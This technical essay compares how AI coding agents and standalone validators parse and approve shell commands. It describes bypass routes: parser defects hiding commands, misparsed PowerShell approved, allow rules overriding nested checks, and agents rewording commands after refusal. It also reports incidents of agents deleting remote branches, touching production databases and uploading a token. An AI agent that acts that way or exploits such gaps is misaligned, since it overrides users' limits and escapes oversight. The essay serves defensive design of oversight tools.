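On 24 July 2025, pull request 1668 enabled Codex to approve commands joined by operators. Until then, the Rust version of Codex could recognize `grep -R "Cargo.toml" -n` as safe, but not the same search followed by `|| true`. An earlier TypeScript version had handled such lines with the shell-quote library, which returns a flat sequence of words and operators. The tree-sitter-bash grammar, which OpenAI's developers were already using elsewhere in Codex, also shows how the words and operators nest.

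The pull request states its principle in general terms. If two expressions are each safe and a safe operator joins them, the combination is safe:

*safe*(*E*₁) ∧ *safe*(*E*₂) ⟹ *safe*(*E*₁ *op* *E*₂), for *op* ∈ {`&&`, `||`, `;`, `|`}.

This rule can be applied repeatedly to cover chains of any length. It works well for Codex's trusted programs, which mostly print text, but it doesn't hold in general. A pipe can connect a program that reads private files to one that sends data over the network, and a user may have good reasons to allow each of them separately. Agentforce Vibes, Salesforce's coding agent, always requires manual approval for pipelines and redirections, partly because they could help send data out. As a result, users must also approve commands like `git log --oneline | head -5`.

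Pull request 1668 left out subshells, so Codex still refused `ls || (pwd && echo hi)` even though all three programs were trusted. The developers noted that a later change could add support, but the file's tests still required Codex to refuse the command in a version from 2026. Postponing this was safe because leaving a construct off the list only causes approval prompts.

Codex has also accepted concatenated words since December 2025, so it no longer refuses a search such as `rg -n "foo" -g"*.py"` because of the last argument. It still refuses the command if that argument contains a variable.

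In February 2026, *fix(core): canonicalize wrapper approvals and support heredoc prefix* (viyatb-oai and Hurd, 2026) added a separate path to Codex for here-documents, which agents often use to pass a short program to Python. A user's rule for `python3` can now match a shell script containing a here-document if the script has exactly one command. If the parse is ambiguous, Codex prompts the user as it did before the change.

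This path is looser than the strict rule. It ignores variable assignments and extra redirections attached to the command because they don't alter the argument list. It also doesn't check the Python code in the here-document, so the user has to be willing to let `python3` run any program the model writes.

Codex's developers have also applied the method to PowerShell, Microsoft's shell. OpenAI describes the goal there as checking whether a script is equivalent to a list of `execvp` calls. `execvp` is the Unix function that starts a program from a name and an argument list, so it involves no shell syntax. The original home-made PowerShell parser mistook one special construct for an ordinary word, so Codex approved commands it should have stopped. The developers replaced it with a proper parser. A list of accepted types can't catch this kind of mistake, because `word` is on the list. It also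 can't catch a command that is missing from the tree, as happened with the tree-sitter-bash defect that Li disclosed.

### Claude Code's tree walk

Claude Code follows the same principle with a longer list. According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude Code prompts for a command it can't fully analyze, an allow rule for part of the command, such as one for all `git` commands, doesn't suppress the prompt.

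Anthropic's documentation describes this behavior without naming the parser or the accepted node types. The most detailed account is an independent analysis, *How Claude Code Defends Against Bash Injection*, which describes a version from April 2026 or earlier. According to this analysis, Claude Code parses each command with Tree-sitter and walks the tree, treating each node in one of four ways:

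- For a structural node, such as `program`, it continues to the children.
- It skips a separator, such as `&&`.
- For a `command` node, it extracts the argument list, resolving the text of each word.
- For any type not on its list, it returns the result "too-complex", and the user gets a prompt.

For `npm test && git status`, the walk produces the same two argument lists as Codex's algorithm would.

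The analysis also describes checks that Claude Code runs before relying on the tree. Some detect text that Tree-sitter and the shell are known to interpret differently, including control characters, unusual Unicode spaces and forms that only zsh expands. Another detects a backslash followed by whitespace, which tree-sitter-bash can misread without setting the error flag. The resulting tree may contain only common node types, so the accepted list wouldn't catch the misreading either. Claude Code prompts the user about all such text, because a developer can easily write the same argument with quotation marks.

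After walking the tree, Claude Code checks the arguments it extracted. About twenty shell builtins, such as `eval`, can run their arguments as new shell code. In the tree, that code is just a string, so Claude Code does not approve these builtins automatically, except for a few harmless uses. At the time of the analysis, 23 older checks based on regular expressions ran alongside the tree walk. The program logged cases where the two methods gave different results, which let its developers find mistakes in either.

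This account comes from a single author, and the product changes often. It agrees with Anthropic's documentation on the main point, that unfamiliar structure leads to a prompt. But according to the analysis, Claude Code compares permission rules with argument lists, whereas according to the documentation, it compares them with the text of each command. Perhaps the built-in checks use the arguments and users' rules use the text. Either way, someone writing rules should follow the documentation.

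Users see fewer prompts with Claude Code's longer list. Claude Code ignores an assignment in front of a command if the variable is in a known safe set, so a rule for `npm test` also covers `NODE_ENV=test npm test`. Codex refuses to split any line with such an assignment. Claude Code also accepts `ls > out.txt` if the output file passes a separate check.

Each addition to the approved syntax brings more code that can be wrong, though a validator can mishandle even simple cases. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026) lists an August 2026 fix that makes Claude Code always ask before running malformed commands that end in `&&` or `||`. Before the fix, some of these commands evidently ran without a prompt.

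### What correct parsing leaves to the command rules

When a line contains only syntax on the accepted list, the validator can tell which programs the line will start and with which arguments. It still needs command rules to check whether those arguments are acceptable, and developers have repeatedly had to correct these rules, even for familiar programs.

Git is a good example because the same program can display a log, delete a branch or start another program, depending on its options. In *fix*, viyatb-oai removed several classes of git command from Codex's automatic approvals, including commands that delete branches, options that write output to a file, and settings that can make git run an external program. The parser had read these commands correctly, but the list of safe uses was wrong.

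All ten programs from Codex's first trusted group also appear in Claude Code's built-in set of read-only commands, but even these need attention. For example, `which` shows where another program is located. On 6 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) changed Claude Code to ask before running it with any flag outside a known set. A week earlier, Claude Code's developers had made the shell it starts clear any inherited alias or function called `which`. Without that change, the validator could have approved `which` and the shell could have run something else under that name.

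A validator that accepts only plain commands makes such mistakes easier to find and fix, because each rule checks a fixed list of strings. If the arguments could include variables, the git rules would also have to cover every option a variable might contain.

### The objection from ordinary use

Agents often write commands that go beyond plain words and four operators. The following are all ordinary in development work, and Codex would not split any of them:

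- `npm test 2>&1 | tail -20` shows the end of the test output, including error messages.
- `for f in *.py; do wc -l "$f"; done` counts the lines in each Python file.
- `(cd packages/api && npm test)` runs one package's tests without changing the directory for later commands.

Users who complain about prompts aren't always complaining about syntax that a short list excludes. *Stop asking me* points out that chaining related operations is more efficient than running them separately, but the chain it complains about uses only `&&` and pipes. Codex's list covers both, so the objection applies more to a validator that can't split chains than to one with a short list. The objection to a short list is stronger for redirections, variables and loops.

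Defenders of a short list reply that refusing a command only interrupts the user, who reads it and presses a key to continue. Approving a command by mistake can do far more harm. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehavior includes one incident in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote git branches, and another in which an agent attempted migrations on a production database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeager models, so the danger exists even without an attacker.

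Whether the reply succeeds depends on how carefully people answer. Let *p* be the share of refused commands that would do harm, *h* the average cost of that harm, *d* the probability that the person notices and says no, and *q* the cost of a question. Asking is then worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *h* > *q*.

In the reply, *d* is fixed and close to one, but in practice prompt fatigue lowers it as the number of prompts rises. Needless prompts for `tail` and `wc` therefore make the validator less safe as well as slower. A short list is a good policy for an agent that mostly proposes plain commands, but a poor one if most of the agent's commands trigger a prompt.

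Developers can reduce the number of questions without accepting more syntax. An agent can often restate a command in plain form, for example by naming the files in `wc -l a.py b.py` instead of writing a loop. Codex supports this to some extent, because a rule that forbids a command can include a justification, which Codex may show when it rejects the command. OpenAI recommends naming an alternative in the justification. Codex can also run a command inside its sandbox when no rule covers it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a preset in which commands in the working directory run automatically under the sandbox's restrictions, so Codex doesn't always have to ask about a line it can't split.

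Anthropic's auto mode instead uses classifiers based on language models to review actions in place of the user. This removes most of the interruptions, but the commands that a fixed rule can't settle then depend on a model's judgment.

A short list has another drawback that the reply doesn't address. When Codex doesn't split a script, neither the user's permissions nor their prohibitions match the commands inside it. A rule that forbids `git push` has no effect on a push inside such a script, and Codex handles the script like any other command that no rule covers. A user who wrote the rule to block pushes may get a prompt instead, and might approve it without reading. Claude Code avoids this by applying ask and deny rules to any command it finds in the tree, including those inside subshells and loops, while approving a command automatically only if every part of it qualifies.

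## The case for reading the whole tree and applying rules to every command in it

A deny rule for `git push` can apply to every push in a script, including one inside a loop, if the validator reads the whole syntax tree, collects every simple command and checks each one against the rules. OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Mistral Vibe broadly follow this method, and so do runok and longline, two standalone validators that plug into Claude Code.

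Agents write chains, loops and subshells throughout an ordinary session, and prompting for each one leads to prompt fatigue. *Stop asking me* describes a setup that allows nearly all bash commands, so production deployments run without a prompt too. The post mentions that a deny rule could cover deployments, but the setup relies on Claude Code not deploying unless told to, which leaves no check on a deployment the agent starts by mistake. A validator could have approved the harmless chains and still prompted for deployments.

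A deny rule that works only at the start of a line also gives users false confidence. PraisonAI, a Python framework for building agents, used to match its rules against the full text of a command. Its documentation lists six ways of joining or nesting commands, including `&&`, pipes and subshells, that a deny rule for `rm` missed until the developers added a parser. The parser also stopped the rule from blocking an `echo` that only printed the text of an `rm` command in single quotes.

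### Collecting commands and combining verdicts

The method takes four steps:

1. Parse the text into a syntax tree.
2. Visit every node and collect each simple command, including those in subshells, loops, conditionals and substitutions.
3. If a collected command only starts another program, as `timeout 60 npm test` does, unwrap it and check the inner command, `npm test`.
4. Compare each command with the rules and return the strictest verdict.

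Let the verdicts be ordered allow < ask < deny, and let *C*(*s*) be the commands collected from the text *s*. The decision is then

*decision*(*s*) = max { *rules*(*c*) : *c* ∈ *C*(*s*) }.

In longline's source code, a function called `flatten` gathers the commands. One test gives it `if true; then echo yes; else echo no; fi` and requires at least three results, for `true`, `echo yes` and `echo no`. The shell would run only `true` and `echo yes`, but longline checks both branches. It also keeps text it can't interpret in the results as an "opaque" item, so that text is still there when the rules are applied.

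Taking the strictest verdict settles conflicts between commands, but several rules can also match the same command. According to OpenCode's *Permissions* documentation page, the last matching rule decides the verdict for a single command, and the strictest verdict applies to a line with several commands. If a rule denying `git push *` is followed by one allowing `git push origin docs`, the agent can push the `docs` branch on its own line, but not on a line that also pushes `main`.

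### A nested command, step by step

The following line runs one package's tests with a time limit of 60 seconds and, if they pass, pushes two branches:

`(cd packages/api && timeout 60 npm test) && for b in docs main; do git push origin "$b"; done`

Suppose the user has allowed `cd *` and `npm test`, has denied `git push *`, and wants a prompt for everything else. In tree-sitter-bash, the main parts of the tree are:

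```
program
└── list
    ├── subshell
    │   └── list
    │       ├── command          cd packages/api
    │       ├── "&&"
    │       └── command          timeout 60 npm test
    ├── "&&"
    └── for_statement
        ├── variable_name        b
        ├── word                 docs
        ├── word                 main
        └── do_group
            └── command          git push origin "$b"
```

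The validator finds three simple commands:

| Command in the tree | Command it checks | Matching rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cd packages/api` | the same | allow `cd *` | allow |
| `timeout 60 npm test` | `npm test` | allow `npm test` | allow |
| `git push origin "$b"` | the same | deny `git push *` | deny |

The strictest verdict is deny, so nothing on the line runs. Codex wouldn't split this line, so the deny rule would have no effect.

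Suppose the loop instead runs `git log -1 "$b"` to show the latest commit on each branch, and the user has allowed `git log *`. All three verdicts are then "allow", so the line runs without a prompt.

The validator can deny the push without knowing the value of `b`, because the first two words are enough to match the rule. Approving `git log` is less certain, because the rule allows an argument that the validator hasn't seen.

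### Programs that start other programs

Unwrapping is easy for `timeout 60 npm test`, where the validator only has to skip the number. In general, though, it needs to know how each wrapper reads its own arguments:

| Wrapper | Example | What the validator has to handle |
|---|---|---|
| `env` | `env NODE_ENV=test npm test` | Assignments and options before the program |
| `timeout` | `timeout -k 5 60 npm test` | Options, some of which take a value, and the time limit |
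| `sudo` | `sudo -u deploy npm test` | Options, and a change of user |
| `xargs` | `git ls-files \| xargs wc -l` | Arguments that arrive through the pipe |
| `bash -c` | `bash -c 'npm test && git status'` | A string that is itself shell text |

A validator that isn't programmed to treat `-k` as taking a value would parse `5` as the time limit and `60` as the program name.

Users of runok list wrapper patterns, such as `sudo <cmd>` and `bash -c <cmd>`, in its configuration file. The program extracts the part marked `<cmd>` and evaluates it as a new command, repeating this if that command is also a wrapper.

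With `bash -c`, the validator also needs the exact text that the inner shell will receive. longline therefore labels each argument exact or unsafe based on its form in the tree. Plain words, single-quoted strings and double-quoted strings without backslashes or expansions are exact, and everything else is unsafe. According to comments in the source, the unwrapping code must not parse unsafe text as a command. Under this rule, longline can parse the command inside `bash -c 'npm test'` but not the one inside `bash -c "npm run $task"`.

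With `xargs`, the inner command is incomplete because another program's output supplies the remaining arguments. A rule that allows `wc` with any file still works, but one that depends on particular arguments doesn't. Li's ShellPlan unwraps `env` and `timeout` but refers `xargs` and interpreters such as `python` to a person.

Unwrapping can also discard a wrapper that affects whether the user would allow the command. `timeout` only limits how long a program may run, but `sudo` changes what it may do. A user who has allowed `npm test` hasn't necessarily agreed to run it with administrator rights. It is safer for a validator to check both `sudo` and the command inside it, and apply the stricter verdict.

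The effect of missing a wrapper depends on the default. If the default is to ask, an unknown wrapper leads to a prompt, as happened twice in Li's live trials of Mistral Vibe when a model wrapped its command in another program. If the default is to allow, the line runs even when a deny rule covers the inner command.

### How OpenCode saves approvals and checks paths

When OpenCode asks about a command, the user can approve it once or always. If "always" covered only the exact text of `git commit -m "fix lint"`, the approval would be useless for the next commit, which has a different message. If it covered all of `git`, it would include pushes. OpenCode decides between these with a dictionary of about 130 entries, each of which gives the number of words that identify a command:

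| Approved command | Dictionary entry | What the saved approval covers |
|---|---|---|
| `touch notes.txt` | `touch`: 1 | `touch *` |
| `git commit -m "fix lint"` | `git`: 2 | `git commit *` |
| `npm run dev` | `npm run`: 3 | `npm run dev *` |

OpenCode's *core*, the commit that added the dictionary, contains the lookup function. It starts with all the words of the command and drops them one at a time from the end until it finds an entry, so the entry for `npm run` takes precedence over the one for `npm`. A language model wrote the entries from a prompt that the developers left in the source. They specified in the prompt that options never count as words, but the function counts every word it receives, so other code has to remove the options first.

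For a program that isn't in the dictionary, the function returns the whole command, as the prompt specifies, but a test in the same commit passes only if it returns just the first word. Returning the whole command limits a saved approval to little more than the command the user saw, while returning the first word would extend the approval to every use of that program.

Correct entries can still group commands that a user would want to separate. A permanent approval of `git checkout main` becomes `git checkout *`, which also covers `git checkout .`, a command that discards uncommitted edits. OpenCode limits the damage by never letting a saved approval override a deny rule in the configuration.

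OpenCode also works out which paths a command refers to. Barbaste and colleagues found that the July 2026 version resolved the path arguments of file-handling commands and asked before any of them reached outside the project. The current documentation still describes a check on outside directories, but OpenCode now allows access by default, so users who want a prompt have to add a rule. It also allows nearly everything else by default, so until a new user writes ask or deny rules, OpenCode parses commands but has almost no restrictions to enforce. This matters more in OpenCode than in Codex because OpenCode has no operating-system sandbox behind the rules.

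OpenCode's developers have changed how it parses shell commands. Barbaste and colleagues describe it using tree-sitter grammars for bash and PowerShell. In early documentation for version 2, shell rules instead match the complete command text, which brings back the problems with joined commands. In a later edition of that page, OpenCode again applies rules to separate commands, with tree-sitter as the default parser and its own scanner as an experimental option. In the current edition, that scanner is the default and covers bash, zsh, POSIX `sh` and PowerShell. OpenCode doesn't run a command if the scanner can't safely analyze it.

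The switch is probably recent, since Li found tree-sitter-bash in a development build from 12 November 2026. The new scanner lets OpenCode handle zsh deliberately, and OpenCode's developers can fix parsing bugs without waiting for a new grammar. But fewer people use the scanner than use tree-sitter-bash, so its bugs may take longer to find, and Li's results for OpenCode may not apply to it.

### Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Mistral Vibe

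These three agents also parse commands with tree-sitter-bash but add different checks to the basic method.

Google's Gemini CLI reads its rules from configuration files and gives each rule a priority. The user also selects an approval mode for the session. Barbaste and colleagues list four: one prompts the user about each action, one permits only reading, one approves file edits but still prompts the user about shell commands, and one approves everything. Before running a command, Gemini CLI removes environment variables that look like passwords or access tokens, which limits what a wrongly approved command can leak.

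Alibaba's Qwen Code checks whether a shell command would edit a file. If so, a user's rule against editing applies to the command, even though the agent isn't using its editing tool. This is useful because people tend to think about what they want to protect and may not know every program that can write a file. In Li's trials with restrictive rules, this was the only check in any product that blocked a test command the model had submitted unchanged.

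Li also found a flaw in how Qwen Code combines verdicts. Its built-in check correctly asked for confirmation of certain nested commands, but a user's allow rule for the outer command could turn that verdict into an approval. A validator can prevent this by taking the strictest verdict across its own checks and the user's rules.

Mistral Vibe has fifteen checks for individual programs because options can make even a familiar program harmful, as Codex's developers found with git. Vibe also checks for paths outside the project and by default approves a list of read-only commands, such as `ls` and `grep`. Users can add their own scripts, called hooks, that refuse or rewrite a command before Vibe applies its permission rules. Like OpenCode, Vibe has no operating-system sandbox, so more depends on these checks.

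Li tested agents on 55 cases in which familiar inspection programs are used to write files or start other programs. Vibe allowed 20 of them, while six of the other seven agents allowed between 39 and 47. The fifteen checks evidently help, but they are too few to cover what common programs can do.

### runok and longline

A standalone validator lets users keep their agent and replace only its approval rules. Claude Code can run an outside program before each tool call, and runok and longline both use this feature. Both are written in Rust and use tree-sitter-bash.

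runok concentrates on making rules match what the user meant. The rule `git [-C *] commit *` covers a commit whether or not the agent first names a directory with `-C`, and `-f|--force` covers both spellings of an option. Rules can also depend on conditions in the environment, and runok can run a command in a sandbox.

Like a rule in Codex, a deny rule in runok can include an alternative. For example, a user can forbid `git push --force`, which can overwrite other people's work, and suggest `--force-with-lease`, which won't overwrite commits that are missing from the agent's copy of the repository. When the agent runs the new command, runok checks it against the same rules.

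Most of these validators are under active development:

| Validator | Version | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 2.3.0 | Active in November 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | 0.70.0 | Current in November 2026, but closed to many individual users |
| Qwen Code | 0.28.3 | Current in November 2026 |
| Mistral Vibe | 3.1.4 | Current in November 2026 |
| runok | 0.2.0 | Unclear |
| longline | 0.15.3 | Unclear |

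This section covers the versions of the four agents that Li tested. Google is moving individual users of Gemini CLI to its new Antigravity CLI. According to TechRadar's *Google is making Gemini CLI users switch to its new Antigravity 2.0* (2026), the cutoff for free users and Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers was 18 June 2026. Google will continue to support organizations with Gemini Code Assist licenses and keep Gemini CLI available through paid API keys, according to its *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI*.

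### How much the validator has to get right

The main objection is that a validator needs a correct rule for every construct it interprets. Codex handles eleven named node types. A validator that interprets loops, conditionals, functions, tests and wrappers needs rules for many more, and a mistake in any of them can make it approve a command it should not.

The objection is weaker for constructs that only contain other commands. A validator can find the commands inside a `while` loop without understanding how the loop works, because it can visit every node in the tree and pick out the `command` nodes. This also works for functions. If a script defines a function called `git` that does something else, the commands in the function's body are still in the tree, and the validator checks them like any others.

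Other constructs need their own rules. Tree-sitter-bash labels `export NODE_ENV=test` a `declaration_command`, so a search for `command` nodes misses it, along with redirections. longline treats a test such as `[[ -f package.json ]]` as empty and allows it, which is reasonable for a check that a file exists, but its developers had to make an exception for tests that contain a command substitution. Checking paths is even harder, because the validator has to interpret relative paths from the new directory after a `cd` and return to the old one when a subshell ends. OpenCode describes its directory inference as "best-effort".

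These gaps affect allow and deny verdicts differently. Let *C* be the commands the shell could run and *F* the commands the validator found. A deny verdict is justified if a single command in both sets is forbidden, even if the validator missed all the others. An allow verdict is justified only if

*C* ⊆ *F*,

that is, if the validator missed nothing, and if it also read each command correctly. Reading more of the tree can therefore only help a deny rule, apart from some unnecessary refusals. For an allow rule, each additional construct saves prompts but adds a way to be wrong. The tree-sitter-bash defect that hid a command from Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI shows the difference, because a deny rule for the hidden command had nothing to match, and the visible command was enough for an approval.

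Reading the whole tree doesn't by itself make a validator permissive. In Li's tests, Mistral Vibe wrongly allowed 2 of 316 commands that weren't read-only, the same number as Codex, while OpenCode allowed 48. A validator's rules for the commands it finds evidently matter as much as how many constructs it reads.

Codex could apply deny rules throughout the tree, as Claude Code does, without approving any new syntax. When it can't split a script, it could search the tree for commands the user has forbidden and refuse the script if it finds one. This would block the push inside the loop in the example above. It would still miss a push that isn't in the text, for instance if the agent runs `npm run release` and the project's release script contains `git push`.

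## The case for treating the tree as evidence in a risk score

Even a perfect parse doesn't settle whether a command does harm. Copying a build directory to a server is routine, but copying a file of access tokens there can leak them, and the two commands can use the same program and have syntax trees of the same shape. Anthropic's incident log includes a case in which an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal compute cluster. An early version of ShellPlan, which had no rules for programs' arguments, allowed 32 of Li's 55 misuses of inspection programs.

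Liu and colleagues therefore treat the tree as one kind of evidence among several. Their validator, CARE, also checks what a program is for, which paths the command touches and whether it matches a known risky pattern. It combines all of this evidence into a single number, so several weak signals together can be enough to block a command. It also decides on commands that nobody wrote a rule for, and it records every score behind each decision, so a reviewer can see why it blocked a command.

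The tool sh-guard takes a similar approach. Its package page, *Semantic shell command safety classifier for AI coding agents*, describes a scorer built on tree-sitter-bash that weighs a command's intent and whether its target lies in the project, the home directory or the wider system. The scorer also follows data through pipes to detect leaks of private files. These are the developers' own claims, whereas Liu and colleagues published a full evaluation of CARE.

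### From command text to four scores

CARE first rewrites the command into a standard form. It removes some wrappers, so `sh -c 'npm test'` becomes `npm test`, simplifies quotation marks, and decodes some encoded text. It does this in one pass without running anything, and keeps the original words for later checks. Different spellings of a command then tend to get the same score. But the rewriting adds another source of error, because a mistake makes CARE score a different command from the one the shell runs.

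Bashlex then parses the rewritten text. CARE's later steps use the program names, arguments, operators, redirections and substitutions from the tree. In a test with 65 dangerous bash commands, bashlex could not parse 11%, including some with deeply nested process substitution. Those failures did not lead to approvals, because CARE denies unparseable commands that contain high-risk words. All of CARE's fixed analysis, including parsing, takes an average of 0.34 milliseconds per command, so speed isn't a problem either.

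CARE next computes four scores between 0 and 1:

| Score | What it measures | Typical values |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The riskiest construct in the tree | 0.05 for an ordinary pipe, 0.30 for a command substitution, 1.00 for a pipe into an interpreter |
| Purpose | The kind of program, with additions for risky options or targets | 0 for `grep`, 0.15 for `cp`, 0.40 for `rsync`, 0.75 for `sudo` |
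| Path | The most sensitive path, and whether the command reads or writes it | 0 inside the project, 0.10 for reading under `/etc`, 0.70 for writing there |
| Pattern | The strongest match among 139 rules | The rule's confidence, multiplied by a weight for its source |

The path score distinguishes reading from writing because many harmless commands read system files. For example, `cat /etc/os-release` shows which version of Linux is running, while a write under `/etc` can change how the whole machine behaves. Credentials score at least 0.85 whether they are read or written, since reading them is enough to leak them.

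Ninety-two of the pattern rules come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques, and 31 come from GTFOBins, a catalog of Unix programs that can help someone get around restrictions. Liu and colleagues wrote the other 16 themselves. They give the MITRE ATT&CK rules a weight of 1.00, the GTFOBins rules 0.85, and their own rules 0.60.

### The weighted sum and the middle band

For a command *c*, CARE adds the four scores with fixed weights:

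*score*(*c*) = 0.3 × *purpose*(*c*) + 0.3 × *path*(*c*) + 0.3 × *pattern*(*c*) + 0.1 × *structure*(*c*).

With the default thresholds, it allows the command if the total is below 0.15, denies it at 0.35 or more, and issues a provisional warning for anything in between. Liu and colleagues chose the weights and thresholds on a separate set of commands before the main test.

The tree's structure has little direct influence under these weights. It contributes at most 0.10, which is below even the lower threshold. Each of the other scores contributes at most 0.30, so a total of 0.35 requires at least two kinds of evidence.

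One very strong signal can therefore end up in the middle band. To avoid leaving such cases to a language model, CARE denies a command in that band immediately if any of three conditions holds:

- It writes to a protected path or touches credentials.
- It matches a catalog rule whose weighted confidence is at least 0.80.
- Its purpose score is at least 0.70 and its program belongs to a high-risk class.

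CARE sends the remaining commands in the band to Qwen3-Coder-30B, a language model from Alibaba, along with the score and the rules that matched. The model answers "safe" or "dangerous" and is instructed to choose "dangerous" when unsure. No person takes part in the decision. If it runs without the model, which is also an option, CARE blocks the entire middle band.

Liu and colleagues give an example in which a developer's agent copies a build directory to another machine:

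`rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/`

| Evidence | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose: network transfer | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.120 |
| Path: nothing sensitive | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Pattern: transfer between machines | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.225 |
| Structure: no risky construct | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.345 |

The total is 0.005 below the threshold for denial. None of the three conditions holds, so the command goes to the model. The model classifies it as safe, and CARE allows it. Without the model, CARE would block it.

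The example also shows a weakness of adding scores. The purpose and pattern scores both rise because the command sends files to another machine, so the sum counts the same fact twice. A harmless command can therefore get a high total from only one reason for concern.

CARE allows unrecognized programs by default. Its list covers about 250 program names, and any other program gets a purpose score of 0.35. If nothing else about the command looks risky, the total is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, and the command runs. Codex and Claude Code, by contrast, don't automatically approve syntax they don't recognize.

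### Results on 549 commands

The main test used 220 dangerous commands and 329 safe ones. Most of the dangerous commands came from Atomic Red Team, a public library of simulated attacks, and from a benchmark of risky code. The safe ones came mostly from NL2Bash, a collection of shell commands paired with English descriptions. Liu and colleagues did not split commands based on the same template between the tuning and test sets, so none of the 549 test commands was a near copy of one used for tuning.

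They report F1, which is the harmonic mean of two shares: how many of the blocked commands are dangerous, and how many of the dangerous commands the validator blocks. The false-positive rate is the share of safe commands that it blocks. The counts below follow from their percentages:

| Validator | F1 | Dangerous commands missed (of 220) | Safe commands blocked (of 329) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
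| CARE | 85.64% | 53 | 3 | 2.32 ms |
| CARE without the language model | 84.99% | 53 | 6 | 0.34 ms |
| OpenClaw4Layer, the best static rule baseline | 72.62% | 94 | 1 | 0.02 ms |
| The same language model judging every command | 73.09% | 72 | 37 | 45.90 ms |
| Granite Guardian, IBM's safety classifier | 65.58% | 39 | 151 | 17.25 ms |

An F1 of 85.64% may sound as if CARE misses about one dangerous command in seven, but the real share is higher. If *t* is the number of dangerous commands blocked and *f* the number of safe ones blocked, then for this test

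F1 = 2*t* / (*t* + *f* + 220).

The false-positive rate of 0.91% means CARE blocked 3 safe commands (*f* = 3). Its F1 score gives 0.8564 = 2*t* / (*t* + 223), where *t* is the number of dangerous commands it blocked. Solving gives *t* = 167, so CARE missed 53 of the 220 dangerous commands, or 24.1%. F1 is high despite these misses because 167 of the 170 commands CARE blocked were dangerous.

The language model adds little here. It judged 23 commands and allowed three, all harmless `rsync` transfers, and a difference that small could be due to chance. The comparison with static rules also calls for some caution, because OpenClaw4Layer is Liu and colleagues' reimplementation of another team's published design.

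The results support the claim that structure alone is a weak indicator of harm. When Liu and colleagues removed the structural layer from the version without a language model, F1 fell by only 1.79 percentage points. Removing the purpose score lowered it by 26.68 points, the path score by 16.95 and the pattern score by 9.50. A validator may still need a parser, because if it splits a command incorrectly, it may check the wrong program or path. Most of the test commands were probably short enough to split by simpler means, so the small loss from removing structure doesn't show that a parser is unnecessary.

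A small change to the lower threshold changes the results substantially. At 0.10 instead of 0.15, the version without the model catches 96.82% of the dangerous commands but blocks 23.10% of the safe ones. Unknown programs score 0.105 and plain network transfers score 0.12. Both scores fall between the two thresholds, which probably explains much of the difference. No tested setting combined that detection rate with a low false-positive rate.

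CARE also blocked a larger share of harmless commands on other test sets, between 8.13% and 13.04%. Liu and colleagues had deliberately included safe commands that look risky, such as ones that delete temporary files. On 300 ordinary shell tasks, CARE blocked only one command, and the agent completed 57.00% of the tasks, compared with 57.33% without a validator.

Dangerous commands are also far rarer in real use than in the main test. Liu and colleagues consider an example with 10,000 commands, 1% of them dangerous. CARE would stop about 76 of the 100 dangerous commands and block about 90 harmless ones. More than half of its refusals would be mistakes, and F1 would fall to about 57% without any change to CARE itself.

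### Generated attacks in containers

In another test, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder-30B prompts that asked for harmful actions and collected 600 commands. They ran the commands in Docker containers, which isolate programs from the rest of the machine. They counted a command as realized harm if the validator allowed it and it ran successfully, so the measure doesn't show how much damage a command did.

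Without a validator, 74.83% of the commands met this definition. CARE without the language model halved that to 37.33%, but with the model the figure was 52.50%. The model let through 91 more of the 600 commands, even though it had allowed no dangerous ones on the main test.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the model was too lenient because the same model had written the commands. They haven't tested a judge from a different model family, so this remains a guess. Their sensitivity test on the main set is also evidence for using fixed checks over the model. When they turned off the rule that denies access to protected paths and credentials, the model judged 88 commands instead of 23, and CARE's detection rate fell from 75.91% to 70.00%. A team whose main concern is harmful commands would do better to block every command in the middle band or send it to a person.

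CARE's model also receives neither the user's request nor the earlier conversation, so it can't determine whether the user asked for an upload. Claude Code's auto mode uses a model much more widely. It sends every tool call through a classifier and is the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic wants this check to catch dangerous actions that don't match the user's intent, which CARE can't assess from a command alone.

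### Why a score gives no guarantee

A detection rate is measured over a set of commands, so it doesn't guarantee that the next harmful command will be detected. Liu and colleagues call the score for a single command a heuristic, and it isn't the probability that the command will do harm. A harmful command can score low because its program isn't on CARE's list.

Retries make this worse, because an agent may reword a command after a refusal. If each wording independently had a 24.1% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would get through about 56% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower because similar wordings tend to get similar scores, but a rate measured on single commands still understates the risk from an agent that keeps trying.

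Li, by contrast, proves limits on which processes ShellPlan can start and which files those processes can write when a command uses only programs that ShellPlan has specifications for. A higher F1 wouldn't give CARE this kind of guarantee. Li's proof assumes, among other things, that those programs behave as specified, but a reviewer can examine each assumption separately.

Liu and colleagues reply that CARE is meant to complement isolation. They assume the operating system separately enforces file permissions and isolates processes, and they say sandboxing and later audits remain necessary. They also don't cover harm that builds up over several commands, each of which may look innocent. On this view, CARE doesn't need to catch every harmful command, because the sandbox limits what a missed one can do.

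This answer is reasonable for damage outside the project but weaker for damage inside it. `rm -r dist` deletes build output that the next build will recreate, while `rm -r src` deletes the source code. CARE's path score is zero for both commands because both directories are in the project. A sandbox that lets the agent edit the project will usually permit both as well.

A validator can use a risk score only to make verdicts stricter, so that no approval depends on it. Fixed rules would decide what may run automatically, and a high score could change an allow verdict to ask. A dangerous command with a low score would be no more likely to run than under the rules alone, and a false alarm would add one prompt.

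## The case for running the parsed plan instead of the original text

A validator that approves a syntax tree and then passes the original text to a shell has to predict how the shell will read that text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) states that a command may run without an approval request only if the validator reads every character exactly as every supported shell would. Joshi reports that the validator in his own desktop agent, Crewroom, doesn't meet this requirement.

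Li proposes to make the prediction unnecessary. If the program that approves the tree also carries it out, no shell reads the text again:

- Usual design: if *rules*(*parse*(*s*)) = allow, run *shell*(*s*).
- Li's design: let *P* = *compile*(*s*); if *rules*(*P*) = allow, run *exec*(*P*).

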